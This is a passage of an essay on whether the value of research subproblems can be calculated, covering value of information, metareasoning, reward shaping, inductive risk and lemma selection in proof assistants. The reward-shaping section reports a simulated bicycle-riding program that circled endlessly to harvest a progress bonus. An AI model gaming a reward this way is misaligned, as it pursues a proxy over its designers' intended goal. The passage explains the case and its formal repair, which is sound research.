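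Let A be the question about enzymes, with a value of 10 in its own right, and let B be the sequencing technique, which matters only for what it helps biologists find out. With weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the equations are

vA = 10 + 0.5vB

vB = 0.4vA

The solution is 12.5 for the enzymes and 5 for the technique. Following the value around the loop gives the same result. The enzymes begin with 10 and pass 4 to the technique, which passes 2 back. The next trip returns 0.4 and the one after that 0.08, so the enzymes' total approaches 12.5.

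This works because each trip passes on only a fifth of the value. If both weights were 1, each trip would pass on the full value and add another 10. The equations would have no solution, because vA would have to equal both vB and 10 + vB. Larger weights can produce nonsensical solutions. If A inherited twice B's value and B inherited all of A's, the only solution would be −10 for both, although every number put into the equations is positive.

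Without the source, b is 0 for every item. If the weights are small enough for the equations to have a unique solution, every value is then 0. This restates the regress argument in Magnus's discussion, since items that only inherit significance have none to pass on. But if both weights in the loop are 1, any two equal values satisfy the equations, so two trivial questions could each have a value of a million, derived only from the other. Whoever sets the weights therefore has to rule out such cases before relying on the results.

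The extra 2.5 for the enzymes is also doubtful. In this example, better sequencing matters only because it helps to answer the question about enzymes. Once biologists have fully answered that question, they have no further use for the improvement, so the answer is worth 10. The extra value makes sense only if biologists work in stages, so that early findings about enzymes improve the technique, which then helps with later findings. But a graph that listed the early and late questions separately would have no loop.

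### What a weight would have to mean

The most natural reading of a link's weight is the share of a full answer's value that people can expect from answering the lesser question. In the syphilis example, the cause was worth 20 and the seasonal study 4, so the link would have a weight of 0.2. But this share changes with the value of relieving symptoms, even when the probabilities stay the same.

| Payoff from relieving symptoms | Value of learning the cause | Value of the seasonal study | Implied weight |
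|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 70 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

This is a problem for the division of labour that Magnus describes between the public and the experts. An expert can estimate how probable a seasonal pattern is under each possible cause. But to turn that estimate into a weight, the expert would also have to know what the authority could do with the answer and how much people value each outcome. So the public could not set the sources once and then leave the weights to someone who knew only the science.

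A weight would also have to stay the same whatever other options were available. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which this fails, which can be restated as a choice among three treatments. The first has a payoff of either −1.5 or 1.5, and the second of either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probabilities. The payoff of the third is already known. A trial of the first or second treatment reveals its exact payoff but subtracts 0.2 from the total.

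If the third treatment has a payoff of 0, starting with a test of the first treatment improves on choosing a treatment immediately by 0.05, while starting with the second improves on it by only about 0.01. If the third treatment has a payoff of 1, the order reverses, with a gain of 0.2 from starting with the second and about 0.14 from starting with the first, although nothing about those two treatments has changed. These figures allow for running the other trial afterwards whenever that is worthwhile. A score that depended only on a question's own properties would have to rank the trials the same way in both cases, and so would be wrong in one of them.

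When there is only one route to the goal, one can find a result's value by multiplying the goal's value by the link weights along the chain. Suppose a theorem is worth 40, and a lemma would yield it with probability 0.5 and otherwise be no help. If nobody has another way to reach the theorem, the lemma is worth 20. A smaller result that offers the only route to the lemma, and yields it with probability 0.3, is worth 6. But many theorems need several lemmas, which are then complements, and many have more than one possible proof, which makes the lemmas in different proofs substitutes.

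These examples show that the value-of-information formula has to cover the whole decision, including the available actions, the payoffs and the other questions that people might answer. They do not show that derived significance cannot be calculated, because every figure in them comes from that formula.

### The cost of an exact ranking

The amount of computation grows quickly when it has to cover the whole decision. A laboratory with 30 possible yes-or-no tests and money for ten has about 30 million sets of tests to compare. Each set has 1,024 possible combinations of results, and the laboratory would have to find the best action for each combination.

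Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, show that there is probably no general way around this. A graphical model is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with probabilities attached, that shows which depend directly on which. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest kinds, has a single hidden cause and several signs that are independent of one another once the cause is fixed. A disease and its symptoms might fit this pattern. Computing the probability of the disease from a given set of symptoms is easy in such a model, but computing the value of information is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. Even approximating it within a fixed factor is hard unless P = NP, that is, unless a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

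Choosing the best set of tests within a budget is harder still. Krause and Guestrin show that this problem is complete for the class NP^PP on polytrees, which are networks that contain no loops even if one ignores the direction of the arrows. A typical problem in this class asks whether some setting of one group of variables makes a formula true for most settings of another group. Choosing the tests is like finding a setting of the first group, and averaging over the possible results is like checking the settings of the second. The problem remains hard even if the laboratory can wait for each result before choosing the next test.

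These theorems concern the hardest cases of each kind, so a particular laboratory's problem may still be easy. When the quantities form a chain, as successive readings from one sensor do, Krause and Guestrin can find the best set exactly. They tested their method on hourly temperatures from a building, choosing which of 24 readings to take. When they allowed fewer than about half of the readings, the exact method reduced expected uncertainty by several percent more than a greedy method, which adds whichever single reading helps most at each step. In a task that involved locating regions of DNA, the exact method made 25 percent fewer errors than the greedy method after six observations.

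The hardness results do not support human judgement over calculation. A scientist who picks ten good tests out of 30 has not compared all 30 million possible sets of ten either. Polanyi may be right that scientists cannot state the method they use, but unless their problems happen to be easy, that method must also be a shortcut.

### Deciding how long to decide

Lemmas raise a separate difficulty, because proving one would be worth nothing to the ideal agent in Good's theorem. That agent knows all the consequences of what it accepts, and a lemma follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, discusses a similar case from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which somebody has to bet on a distant digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, but the gambler does not know it, and working it out may take more effort than the bet is worth.

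Good's solution was to let probabilities change through thought alone. A step of reasoning works like an experiment, because the person does not know beforehand what it will reveal. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built this idea into a theory of how programs should choose their calculations. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarises it, the value of a computation is how much the decision is expected to improve if the program carries it out and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the program should stop and act.

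Icard gives the example of a scientist who has to report whether roads will be icy. Reporting immediately has an expected payoff of −2.5. Running a rough simulation first raises it to about −1.1, and attempting an exact calculation raises it to −0.4. The expected payoff becomes positive if the scientist first checks whether the exact calculation is feasible and runs the simulation if it is not, so thinking about which method to use is worth the effort.

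The theory also works in practice. Icard reports that Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello was thirteen times as efficient as alpha-beta search, the standard method, because it examined the lines of play most likely to change its choice of move.

However, choosing the best computation is also a computation. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that this choice takes time and is often harder than the original problem. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (2024) states that the higher-level problem is always at least as hard as the one below it. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, derive hardness results for three settings that most real systems of this kind would have to handle. The choice can also lead to a regress, a problem Icard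 traces to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. If people had to work out how long to deliberate before every decision, and then how long to spend working that out, and so on, they would never begin.

Icard proposes to stop the regress with a quick check that involves no deliberation. At each step the agent either thinks or acts, depending on a few simple cues such as how much is at stake. If the check leads to more thinking, the agent may use the time to consider how best to think, and the check then runs again. The effort the check takes has to be small enough to ignore.

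Russell and Subramanian instead move the decision from the agent to its designer, who calculates once, before the program runs, which program would do best on a given machine and a given range of problems. They construct such programs for a simple model of an automated mail-sorting facility. Moving the decision stops the regress for the program, but the designer has to know what problems the program will be given and how often. Kitcher doubted that anyone has this knowledge for science as a whole.

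A program can also learn to estimate the value of its computations. *Learning to select computations* estimates this value from quantities that are easier to calculate, including the value of taking just one more step and the value of having perfect information. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses Russell and Wefald's idea in training, with a reward that balances a model's performance on a task against how much reasoning it does. The model can then learn to reason less on easy problems without calculating the value of each step.

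### Rewards for intermediate steps

A developer could go further and reward a program for steps that seem likely to help, such as each lemma it proves. These rewards are stand-in measures, and they can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that has to travel through a series of positions to a goal. The move that reaches the goal earns 100, and every other move loses 1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to each of these other moves that goes towards the goal. The bicycle can now gain 2 by moving forwards, lose 1 by moving back, and repeat this forever.

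| Rewards | Forward move | Backward move | Forward and back again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 added for moving forward | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 added for moving forward and 3 subtracted for moving back | 2 | −4 | −2 |

This has happened in practice. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

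The last row of the table repairs the problem, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that the same repair works in general. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If the added rewards have this form, every policy that is best with them is also best without them, and the reverse holds too. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each state.) If they do not have this form, there is some problem in which they change the best policy. A designer who knows nothing more about the problem therefore has no guarantee.

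The proof is easiest to see without discounting (γ = 1). Along any route, each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added, so the total bonus is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Every route between the same two states therefore earns the same total bonus, and the bonus cannot make one route better than another.

This suggests rewarding a theorem-proving program for changes in an estimate of how close it is to the main theorem, not for the number of lemmas it proves. The estimate would serve as the potential. A program that proved a hundred easy lemmas without improving the estimate would earn no reward. If it abandoned a promising position, it would lose the reward it had earned for reaching it.

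A good estimate is hard to find. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if the potential of each state equalled the best total reward obtainable from it. But a designer who knew those totals would already know the derived significance of every intermediate step, so in practice designers need a cruder estimate. Ng and colleagues show how to build potentials from distance to the goal or from subgoals. In one of their tests, a program had to collect numbered flags in order on the way to a goal. The potential combined the number of flags already collected with a rough estimate of the length of the journey.

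The theorem guarantees that the best policy remains the best, but not that a learner will find it. Using straight-line distance as the potential in Lehman and Stanley's maze would not make a dead end better than the exit, but it could still draw a learner into the dead ends first. The theorem also assumes that the program continues to receive the reward for reaching the goal. If a laboratory scores only intermediate results because the main result is decades away, the theorem gives no assurance that it is pursuing the right thing.

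### What the shortcuts give up

Among the shortcuts for choosing a set of questions, the greedy method, which picks the most informative observation at each step, has the strongest guarantee. In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin consider observations that require equal resources and are independent of one another once the quantity of interest is known. Each new observation then adds less information the more observations the researcher has already made, so the greedy method captures at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the information in the best set of the same size. No fast method can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP.

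The two gene questions fail the condition, because anyone who knows whether the positions match can infer one position from the other. The two syphilis studies meet it, but the guarantee concerns uncertainty, not payoffs. A greedy method that counted payoffs would reject both studies when relieving symptoms has a payoff of 70, although together they are worth 4. A method that counted information would accept both but, like EPIG, would do so regardless of the payoffs.

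Researchers can recover some of this loss by scoring small groups of questions as well as single ones. With 100 candidate questions, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which a computer can handle if each score takes little computation. But there are more than 17 trillion groups of ten. Researchers would therefore miss a proof that needs ten lemmas, each useless without the others, unless somebody already had a plan for it.

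A program that chooses its next computation can make a similar compromise. Under the simplest rule, which Hay and colleagues call myopic, the program assumes that it can run at most one more computation. It tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several results. But Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule recommends further computation, the optimal rule does too. The program can therefore trust the myopic rule's recommendation to continue, but not its recommendation to stop.

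Hay and colleagues also propose a "blinkered" rule, which looks any number of steps ahead but considers only one option at a time. In simulations with 25 options, it did significantly better than every other rule they tried, though it still overlooks plans that depend on testing several options together. In a related experiment, they modified a program that plays Go to estimate the value of further simulations when choosing a move. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations allowed per move, it won up to 64 percent of its games against the standard version.

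There is also an easily calculated limit on how much effort a decision deserves. Hay and colleagues prove that, when every computation costs the same, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The same reasoning covers experiments. If learning the cause of syphilis is worth 20 and each study costs 0.5, the best plan will involve at most 40 studies on average. An unlucky investigator may still need more, because a run of conflicting results can leave the question as open as it was at the start.

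Link weights can also be defended as a record of what somebody calculated for one decision. A laboratory could write 0.2 beside the link from the cause of syphilis to the seasonal study and use it to explain a budget, but it would have to recalculate the weight whenever a question was answered, a payoff changed or a new option appeared.

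## Whether goals set in advance settle the choices below them

The calculations so far began with numbers for what people want, but real research goals rarely come with such numbers. A goal may be too vague for anyone to rank the subproblems that serve it. People may also change a goal because of what researchers find while pursuing it. In either case, someone who works only from the goal as first stated may choose the wrong subproblem, even if they have all the probabilities right.

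### The missing weight

Suppose a health authority wants to reduce the harm a disease does and can pay for only one of two lines of research. The first would spare 1,000 people a mild case, and the second would spare 20 people a severe one. The second ranks higher only if a severe case counts for more than 50 mild ones, and nobody can tell from the words "reduce the harm" whether it does.

Better evidence moves the switching point but does not remove it. If the first line has a 0.4 probability of success and the second 0.8, the expected numbers are 400 mild cases and 16 severe ones, and the ranking reverses at a weight of 25. The authority still has to decide whether a severe case is worse than 25 mild ones, but it may not need an exact weight. If everyone it consults puts the weight between 60 and 200, the second line comes first whichever of them is right.

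The authority might try to treat the weight as another unknown and average over it. Suppose it thinks 30 and 80 are equally likely to be the right weight. The table gives each line's value on the original figures, counted first in mild cases and then in severe ones.

| | Weight of 30 | Weight of 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line, in mild cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second line, in mild cases | 600 | 1,600 | 1,100 |
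| First line, in severe cases | 33.3 | 12.5 | 22.9 |
| Second line, in severe cases | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The second line scores higher, 1,100 to 1,000, when the results are counted in mild cases, but the first scores higher, 22.9 to 20, when they are counted in severe cases. Both calculations use the same weights and probabilities. The unit would not affect the ranking if people had settled on a weight, but here it does. A program that averaged over the unsettled weight would therefore have a value judgement built into its choice of unit.

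Kitcher's deliberators would avoid the problem if their list of aims gave separate weights to mild and severe cases. But the list has to be as detailed as the choices that depend on it. The deliberators cannot know which distinctions will matter until experts have described the possible projects, so they would have to go back to the list repeatedly.

### Making an end more specific

Philosophers of practical reasoning have discussed this kind of vagueness outside science. For example, people want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends without being clear about what either requires. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, point out that people have to specify such ends before they can work out how to achieve them or rank possible outcomes.

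Aristotle said that people deliberate about what is "toward the end", and Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. It can refer to a means that brings about a settled end, such as a drug that relieves pain, or to a constituent of the end, which in itself counts as achieving all or part of it. A vaccine is a means of reducing the harm of a disease, whereas sparing someone a severe case is itself part of reducing that harm. Experts can estimate what a vaccine will cause, but they cannot use the same methods to discover how much a severe case contributes to the harm, because the case is part of the harm rather than a cause of it.

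Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats making an end more specific as a kind of reasoning distinct from both applying a rule by deduction and finding means. The health authority might restate its goal as preventing death and lasting disability from the disease. The second line of research would then come first, without anyone having to compare a severe case with 50 mild ones. The authority might instead restate the goal as keeping people well enough to work and go to school, which would probably favour the first line. Both are reasonable readings of the original wording.

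Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, asks how people can specify an end without being arbitrary, given that their other ends also bear on how to specify it. An authority that has promised to protect the people worst affected by illness has a reason to choose the first restatement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), also by Richardson, describes this kind of reasoning as adjusting general aims and particular judgements until they support one another. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick thought that people could rationally resolve a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a higher principle. Richardson disagrees. He thinks that people who revise their aims together may transform the competing considerations instead of weighing them.

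This supports the view that the choice can be rational, but gives less support to the view that it can be mechanical. If the authority had written down all its commitments, a program could check which restatement fits them better. But Richardson says people may also revise their idea of what counts as a good fit. The program would then apply a test that its users were free to change, and its result would be a proposal for them to consider.

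### Choices that evidence and logic leave open

The authority can specify its goal and still leave many choices to the researchers. Brown (2020), in *Science and Moral Imagination*, argues that such choices occur at every stage of an inquiry. Researchers decide whether to use animals or human volunteers, whether to classify people by sex or gender, whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and whether to use a 5 percent or a 1 percent threshold in a statistical test. Often neither evidence nor logic settles these choices at the time.

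Brown uses this to build what he calls the contingency argument. Researchers face a decision wherever a reasonable inquirer could go more than one way, even if they simply follow habit. The options may differ in how they affect things people care about. Anyone whose decisions affect such things ought to take the effects into account, and scientists are not exempt. So scientists ought to make value judgements when they settle such choices.

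Brown considers the objection that research would stop if people had to reflect on every open choice. He answers that reflection also has downsides, so the argument gives people a reason to stop reflecting when continuing would do more harm than good.

He argues against the idea that science should be free of values, but someone who thinks subproblems can be ranked by calculation doesn't need to hold that idea, because on their view values enter through the goal. The goal and its weights may settle a choice that evidence and logic leave open. Suppose a 1 percent threshold would delay a treatment by a year, and a 5 percent threshold would let through more treatments that don't work. The weights the authority gives to illness and wasted money may be enough to choose between the thresholds.

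Brown's argument is stronger where a choice affects something the goal leaves out. Animal experiments might be the fastest way to spare people severe cases, but the goal of reducing the harm of a disease leaves out harm to the animals. Kitcher's moral limits would cover some of these cases, such as experiments on people without their consent. They would not cover everything people care about, and new methods may have effects that nobody considered when setting the limits.

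### Does it help to report only probabilities?

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists could leave all such judgements to the people who use their results. The dispute concerns inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid judging how serious an error would be. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. People should require much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

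In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can assign probabilities and leave the decision to others. For example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but too low for vaccinating children. The hypothesis includes nothing about who will receive the vaccine, so a scientist cannot work out how harmful it would be to accept it if it is false.

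Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so the problem returns. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that people may have a degree of confidence without accepting any further hypothesis about it. But publishing a probability involves more than having a degree of confidence. Brown points out that scientists may be uncertain which probability to assign or, if they give a range, where it should end. They also have to choose a statistical method and consider how readers will understand the result.

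Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier steps. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she argues that scientific reasoning needs ethical or social values even in its internal stages, and that attempts to block this conclusion fail. In Brown's tissue sample example, a pathologist has to classify a borderline slide. Either answer may be wrong, and the answer affects the estimated probability that a chemical causes cancer. The pathologist could report a probability for each slide, as Jeffrey might recommend, but doing the same for every earlier decision about equipment, samples and models would be much harder.

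Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues partly from the form in which advisers must report their results. An adviser whose beliefs do not fit that form exactly has to decide which way to depart from them, and one departure may be more dangerous than the other.

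Jeffrey's reply works less well for deciding which probabilities to find out. A laboratory can report a probability without knowing how anyone will use it, but it cannot investigate every hypothesis, so it needs some reason to test this vaccine for live virus before doing something else. In Jeffrey's own theory, the decision to inquire depends on the value of the answer. He treats Socrates' defence of inquiry in Plato's *Meno* as a bet. If knowledge has a value of 1,000 and wasted effort a value of −1, it is rational to inquire even when the probability of success is 0.001.

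His vaccine example can be extended in the same way, with invented figures. Suppose that a batch has a 1 percent chance of containing live virus, and that each good dose is worth 1. A contaminated dose means a loss of 10 if a monkey receives it and 1,000 if a child does. The untested batch is good enough for monkeys, with an expected payoff of 0.89 a dose. A conclusive test would raise this to 0.99, so the test is worth 0.1 a dose. For children, the untested batch has an expected payoff of about −9 a dose, so withholding it, with a payoff of 0, is better. The test has a 99 percent chance of showing that the batch is safe to use, so it is worth 0.99 a dose. If testing costs 0.5 a dose, it is worth doing for the children but not for the monkeys.

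A laboratory with one known user can still divide the work as Jeffrey suggests, with the user judging how good or bad each outcome would be and the scientists supplying the probabilities. This is harder for general findings because, as Jeffrey observes, a scientific law bears on many different decisions, and a mistake about it matters much more in some than in others. He uses this against Rudner, since there is then no single measure of how bad it would be to accept the law wrongly. For the same reason, learning whether the law is true has no single value until somebody decides which users to count and how much weight to give each.

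Rudner mentions that many philosophers and scientists already accepted that choosing a problem takes a value judgement. They called this judgement "extra-scientific" because people choose a problem before they apply scientific method to it. This separation is harder to maintain for subproblems, because a scientist who chooses the next experiment is already working on the main problem.

### When the findings change the goal

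Even a goal with exact weights may change before the research is finished. Kitcher warns in *Organizing Inquiry* that ideas about significance change between planning research and getting its results, so the value people assign in retrospect may "differ quite radically from that proposed in advance". He leaves open whether people would regret any plan they made or be happy with the results of almost any.

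Kitcher's ideal procedure makes some allowance for this. Once the results are in and people are deciding how to apply them, the deliberators revise their list of aims, the experts update their probabilities, and the arbitrator calculates again. But researchers choose most of their subproblems earlier, in the middle phase, when they pursue the chosen projects as efficiently as they can within the moral limits. Kitcher does not describe any revision of the aims during that phase. A community could repeat the procedure more often, but this would require more deliberation.

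People can revise a weight without changing their aims. Suppose the health authority counts a severe case as 60 mild ones, and a study then shows that many mild cases cause lasting heart damage. The authority might reduce the weight to 30 and so switch to the first line of research. It still wants to reduce harm, but it has learned that mild cases do more harm than it thought. A defender of calculation can handle this with the value-of-information formula by including the possible damage among the uncertain facts before the study begins.

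Sometimes the goal itself changes, as happened in logic. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert wanted to show that mathematics was free of contradictions. He proposed to write it out as a formal system of axioms and rules, then prove the system consistent using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Kurt Gödel began by trying to advance this programme. The work led him to a theorem, published in 1931, which implies that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Most logicians concluded that nobody could reach Hilbert's goal as he had stated it, since such systems seemed to contain all the elementary reasoning he wanted to allow.

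In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, but he used a form of induction that goes beyond those elementary methods. Logicians then took up a different goal, finding out how strong the assumptions must be to prove each system consistent. Someone ranking lemmas in 1930 by their chance of contributing to the proof Hilbert wanted would have had no reason to include this question.

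Describing Hilbert's goal more generally avoids the conclusion that it changed, but leaves the goal too vague to rank Gentzen's proof. A defender of calculation might say that Hilbert really wanted confidence in mathematics, and that an elementary proof was only a means to it. Somebody would then have to judge how much confidence a proof provides if its own assumptions go beyond elementary reasoning. Mathematicians had not needed to settle this while they hoped for something better, so the calculation would still lack a weight it needs.

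In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey argued that people cannot evaluate an end separately from the means it requires and the consequences of reaching it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house accidentally burns down with pigs inside, and the owners discover how good the cooked meat tastes. From then on they build houses, shut pigs in them and burn the houses down. Dewey thought this practice would not be absurd if the value of an end were independent of the means.

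The story is an argument against treating "roast pork" as a complete statement of the goal. It is not by itself an argument against calculation, because anyone could include the loss of the house in the calculation. Dewey's wider view goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, he thought that people should test their value judgements by living by them, and revise them in light of the consequences for everyone, since there is no fixed standard outside human conduct to check them against. Richardson's encyclopedia entry connects this with Mill's idea of "experiments in living", in which people find out whether something works while remaining open about what counts as working.

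If that is right, some research has a value that people can hardly calculate in advance, because it may change the standard they use to judge it. Kitcher sees a related danger in his own ideal, which is that research that always followed people's existing values might rule out studies that would expose their prejudices and change what they hope for. He replies that well-ordered science is a standard for whether people did as well as they could with the understanding they had, not for whether they succeeded. A laboratory can reasonably judge its own choices the same way, but it then has to be ready to change course when its understanding improves.

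### Sending only the value questions back to people

A defender of calculation can accept most of this and propose a compromise. A program would rank the subproblems, find where the ranking depends on an unsettled value, and leave only those questions to people. For the health authority, the question would be whether one severe case counts for more than 50 mild ones. If people said yes, they would not need to agree on an exact weight.

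Brown discusses earlier proposals to defer value judgements in this way, without a machine. The political scientist Roger Pielke wants scientific advisers to offer policy makers a range of options suited to different ends. Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch suggest that advisers map several routes through the open choices in a body of research, each based on different objectives. Brown objects that there are far too many choices for anyone to present. A person's view about the use of animals is also a poor guide to their view of a particular error, so a few sets of values cannot represent all the combinations. He adds that many of the choices, such as the assumptions in climate models, are so technical that an outsider could hardly understand what was at stake.

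Computers weaken the first of these objections. Twenty yes-or-no choices produce more than a million routes, which a program could compare but a committee could not. The program might find that only three of the choices ever affect which subproblem comes first, leaving people with three questions to consider instead of 20. It would still have to explain those questions well enough for people to give answers they would stand by.

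To find these questions, the program has to identify that researchers had an alternative, that the alternatives lead to different outcomes, and that somebody cares about the difference. The first task is hard even for people. Brown reports that Erik Fisher and his collaborators found that researchers do not always see themselves as making decisions. The researchers learned to notice their choices only after repeated conversations about what they were doing, why, and what else they could do. Even when scientists choose deliberately, their reports often describe only what they did, so a program that learned from published papers would have few records of the alternatives.

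The program also needs a range of weights to try. If a severe case could count for anything from zero to a million mild ones, people would have to decide almost every comparison themselves. With a range of only 60 to 200, the program would settle the health authority's choice without consulting anyone. Whoever sets the range is deciding which opinions are reasonable enough to count, which is also a value judgement, although people could make it once for many choices.

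Some choices are easy to miss because they look technical. Suppose people have agreed that a severe case counts for 60 mild ones, so the second line of research leads by 1,200 to 1,000. The researchers then adopt a stricter definition of "severe", under which 10 of the 20 people have only mild cases. With the old weight, the second line's score falls to 610 and the ranking reverses, although nobody's health has changed. The remaining severe cases are worse on average, so people should set a new weight, but a program that treated the definition as record-keeping would not prompt them to.

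It could also miss choices that matter only in combination, like the breeder's two gene questions. Suppose two disputed assumptions would each take 150 off the second line's 1,200 points. Neither would change the order alone, but together they would reduce the score to 900 and put the first line ahead. A program can check every combination of 20 yes-or-no choices, but with 60 there are too many to check, so it would need shortcuts.

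The most serious omissions would be outcomes nobody had listed. Kitcher says supporters of the Human Genome Project told the US Congress about the medical advances it would bring. He thought the immediate result would be many more genetic tests, often with little useful advice for the people tested, and perhaps new forms of discrimination. A program that compared projects only by the diseases they might prevent or cure would not have flagged the risk of discrimination. It could have if somebody had listed discrimination as a possible outcome, even without giving it a weight. A program with wide knowledge of society might list such outcomes itself, perhaps better than a committee would. But it could not show that its list was complete, and Brown argues that people cannot generally tell from the form of a scientific question whether the answer will affect something they value.

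Someone also has to decide who should make each choice. The public pays for the research and may catch the disease, so it should decide how much weight to give a severe case. Other choices may belong to the researcher. Magnus (2024), in *Pragmatism, moral imagination, and existential choices*, suggests that Brown's account leaves out personal existential choices. A mathematician deciding whether to spend ten years on one conjecture may want the program's estimate of success, but would have good reason to object if the program sent the decision to a committee.

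Answers can also go out of date. A program pursuing Hilbert's goal could have detected in 1931 that the probability of reaching it had collapsed, and prompted people for a new goal. It would have had no such signal if the goal had remained within reach but mathematicians had stopped caring about it. To catch such a change, the program would have to check people's goals from time to time, even when its own figures had not changed.

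## How machines choose lemmas in mathematics

A subproblem's significance should be easiest to derive mechanically in mathematical proof. The goal is an exact statement, so nobody has to supply missing weights, and a computer can check whether a lemma has helped to prove it.

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. People or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in its language, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. The large projects of 2026 used the proof assistant Lean, which has a community library of mathematics called Mathlib.

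A dependency graph records which statements each proof in such a library relies on. It resembles a significance graph, but it shows the links a finished proof uses rather than the ones people expected. For finished proofs, mathematicians therefore have something like the true graph that Magnus thought would be useless for planning. His objection still applies to new theorems, because nobody can draw the graph of a proof that does not exist yet.

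### Scoring lemmas by their place in a library

The computer scientists Cezary Kaliszyk and Josef Urban used the graphs of old proofs to help find new ones. Proofs in HOL Light, another proof assistant, consist of many tiny inferences, each of which establishes a statement. Mathematicians name only a small fraction of these statements for later use. In *Lemma Mining over HOL Light* (2013) and *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (2014), Kaliszyk and Urban searched the rest for others worth naming, and gave the best ones to programs that look for proofs automatically.

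One of their scores is

Q = D × U / S

Here S is the length of the statement in symbols. D is the number of routes through the graph from an axiom to the lemma. It is 1 for an axiom, and otherwise the sum of the D values of the statements that the proof uses directly. U is the number of routes from the lemma to a final result, meaning a statement that no proof uses. It is 1 for a final result, and otherwise the sum of the U values of the statements whose proofs use the lemma directly. D × U is therefore the number of routes from an axiom, through the lemma, to a final result, and a short statement on many routes gets a high score.

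Other versions of the score penalise length more heavily, for example by dividing by S². The table compares the two rules for three invented lemmas.

| Lemma | D | U | S | D × U / S | D × U / S² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 0.42 |
| B | 40 | 12 | 60 | 8 | 0.13 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |

The first rule ranks B first and A last, and the second reverses the order. The graph does not determine how much length should count. But Kaliszyk and Urban could decide this without a value judgement, because they could give a prover the lemmas each rule favoured and count how many theorems it proved. They also tried PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, which works like the equation for graphs with loops.

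By the most conservative estimate, lemma mining improved automatic proving over the core HOL Light library by about 5 percent. On Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, proving improved by 21.4 percent over the 2012 methods, but part of that gain came from other changes to the system. Naming one lemma changed the scores of others, so the program had to recalculate them.

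The scores measured how useful a statement had been in past proofs, and the program could pick only from statements those proofs already contained. Kaliszyk and Urban named guessing good new lemmas as the next step. Developers now mostly do this with language models, which write lemmas for the theorem at hand.

### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where many people's AI agents work together to formalise mathematics, writing it in a form that Lean can check. Each theorem has its own entry, and nobody can change the statement once it is public. An agent that takes up a theorem is supposed to search the library first for results it can reuse. It can then prove the theorem outright or submit a "proof-sketch", a complete argument that relies on other statements in the library, some of them unproved.

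Their example is a theorem about cubes that Hao Huang proved in 2019. Any five of the eight corners of an ordinary cube include one that is joined by edges to at least two of the others. In an n-dimensional cube, any set of more than half the corners includes one that is joined to at least √n of the others.

The sketch derives this from three main lemmas. The first is that half the eigenvalues of a certain matrix representing the whole cube equal √n and the other half equal −√n. A matrix is a table of numbers, and its eigenvalues are numbers that characterise it. The second, Cauchy's interlace theorem, implies that if more than half the corners are selected, the part of the matrix for those corners still has an eigenvalue of at least √n. The third is that some selected corner has at least as many selected neighbours as the largest eigenvalue of that part.

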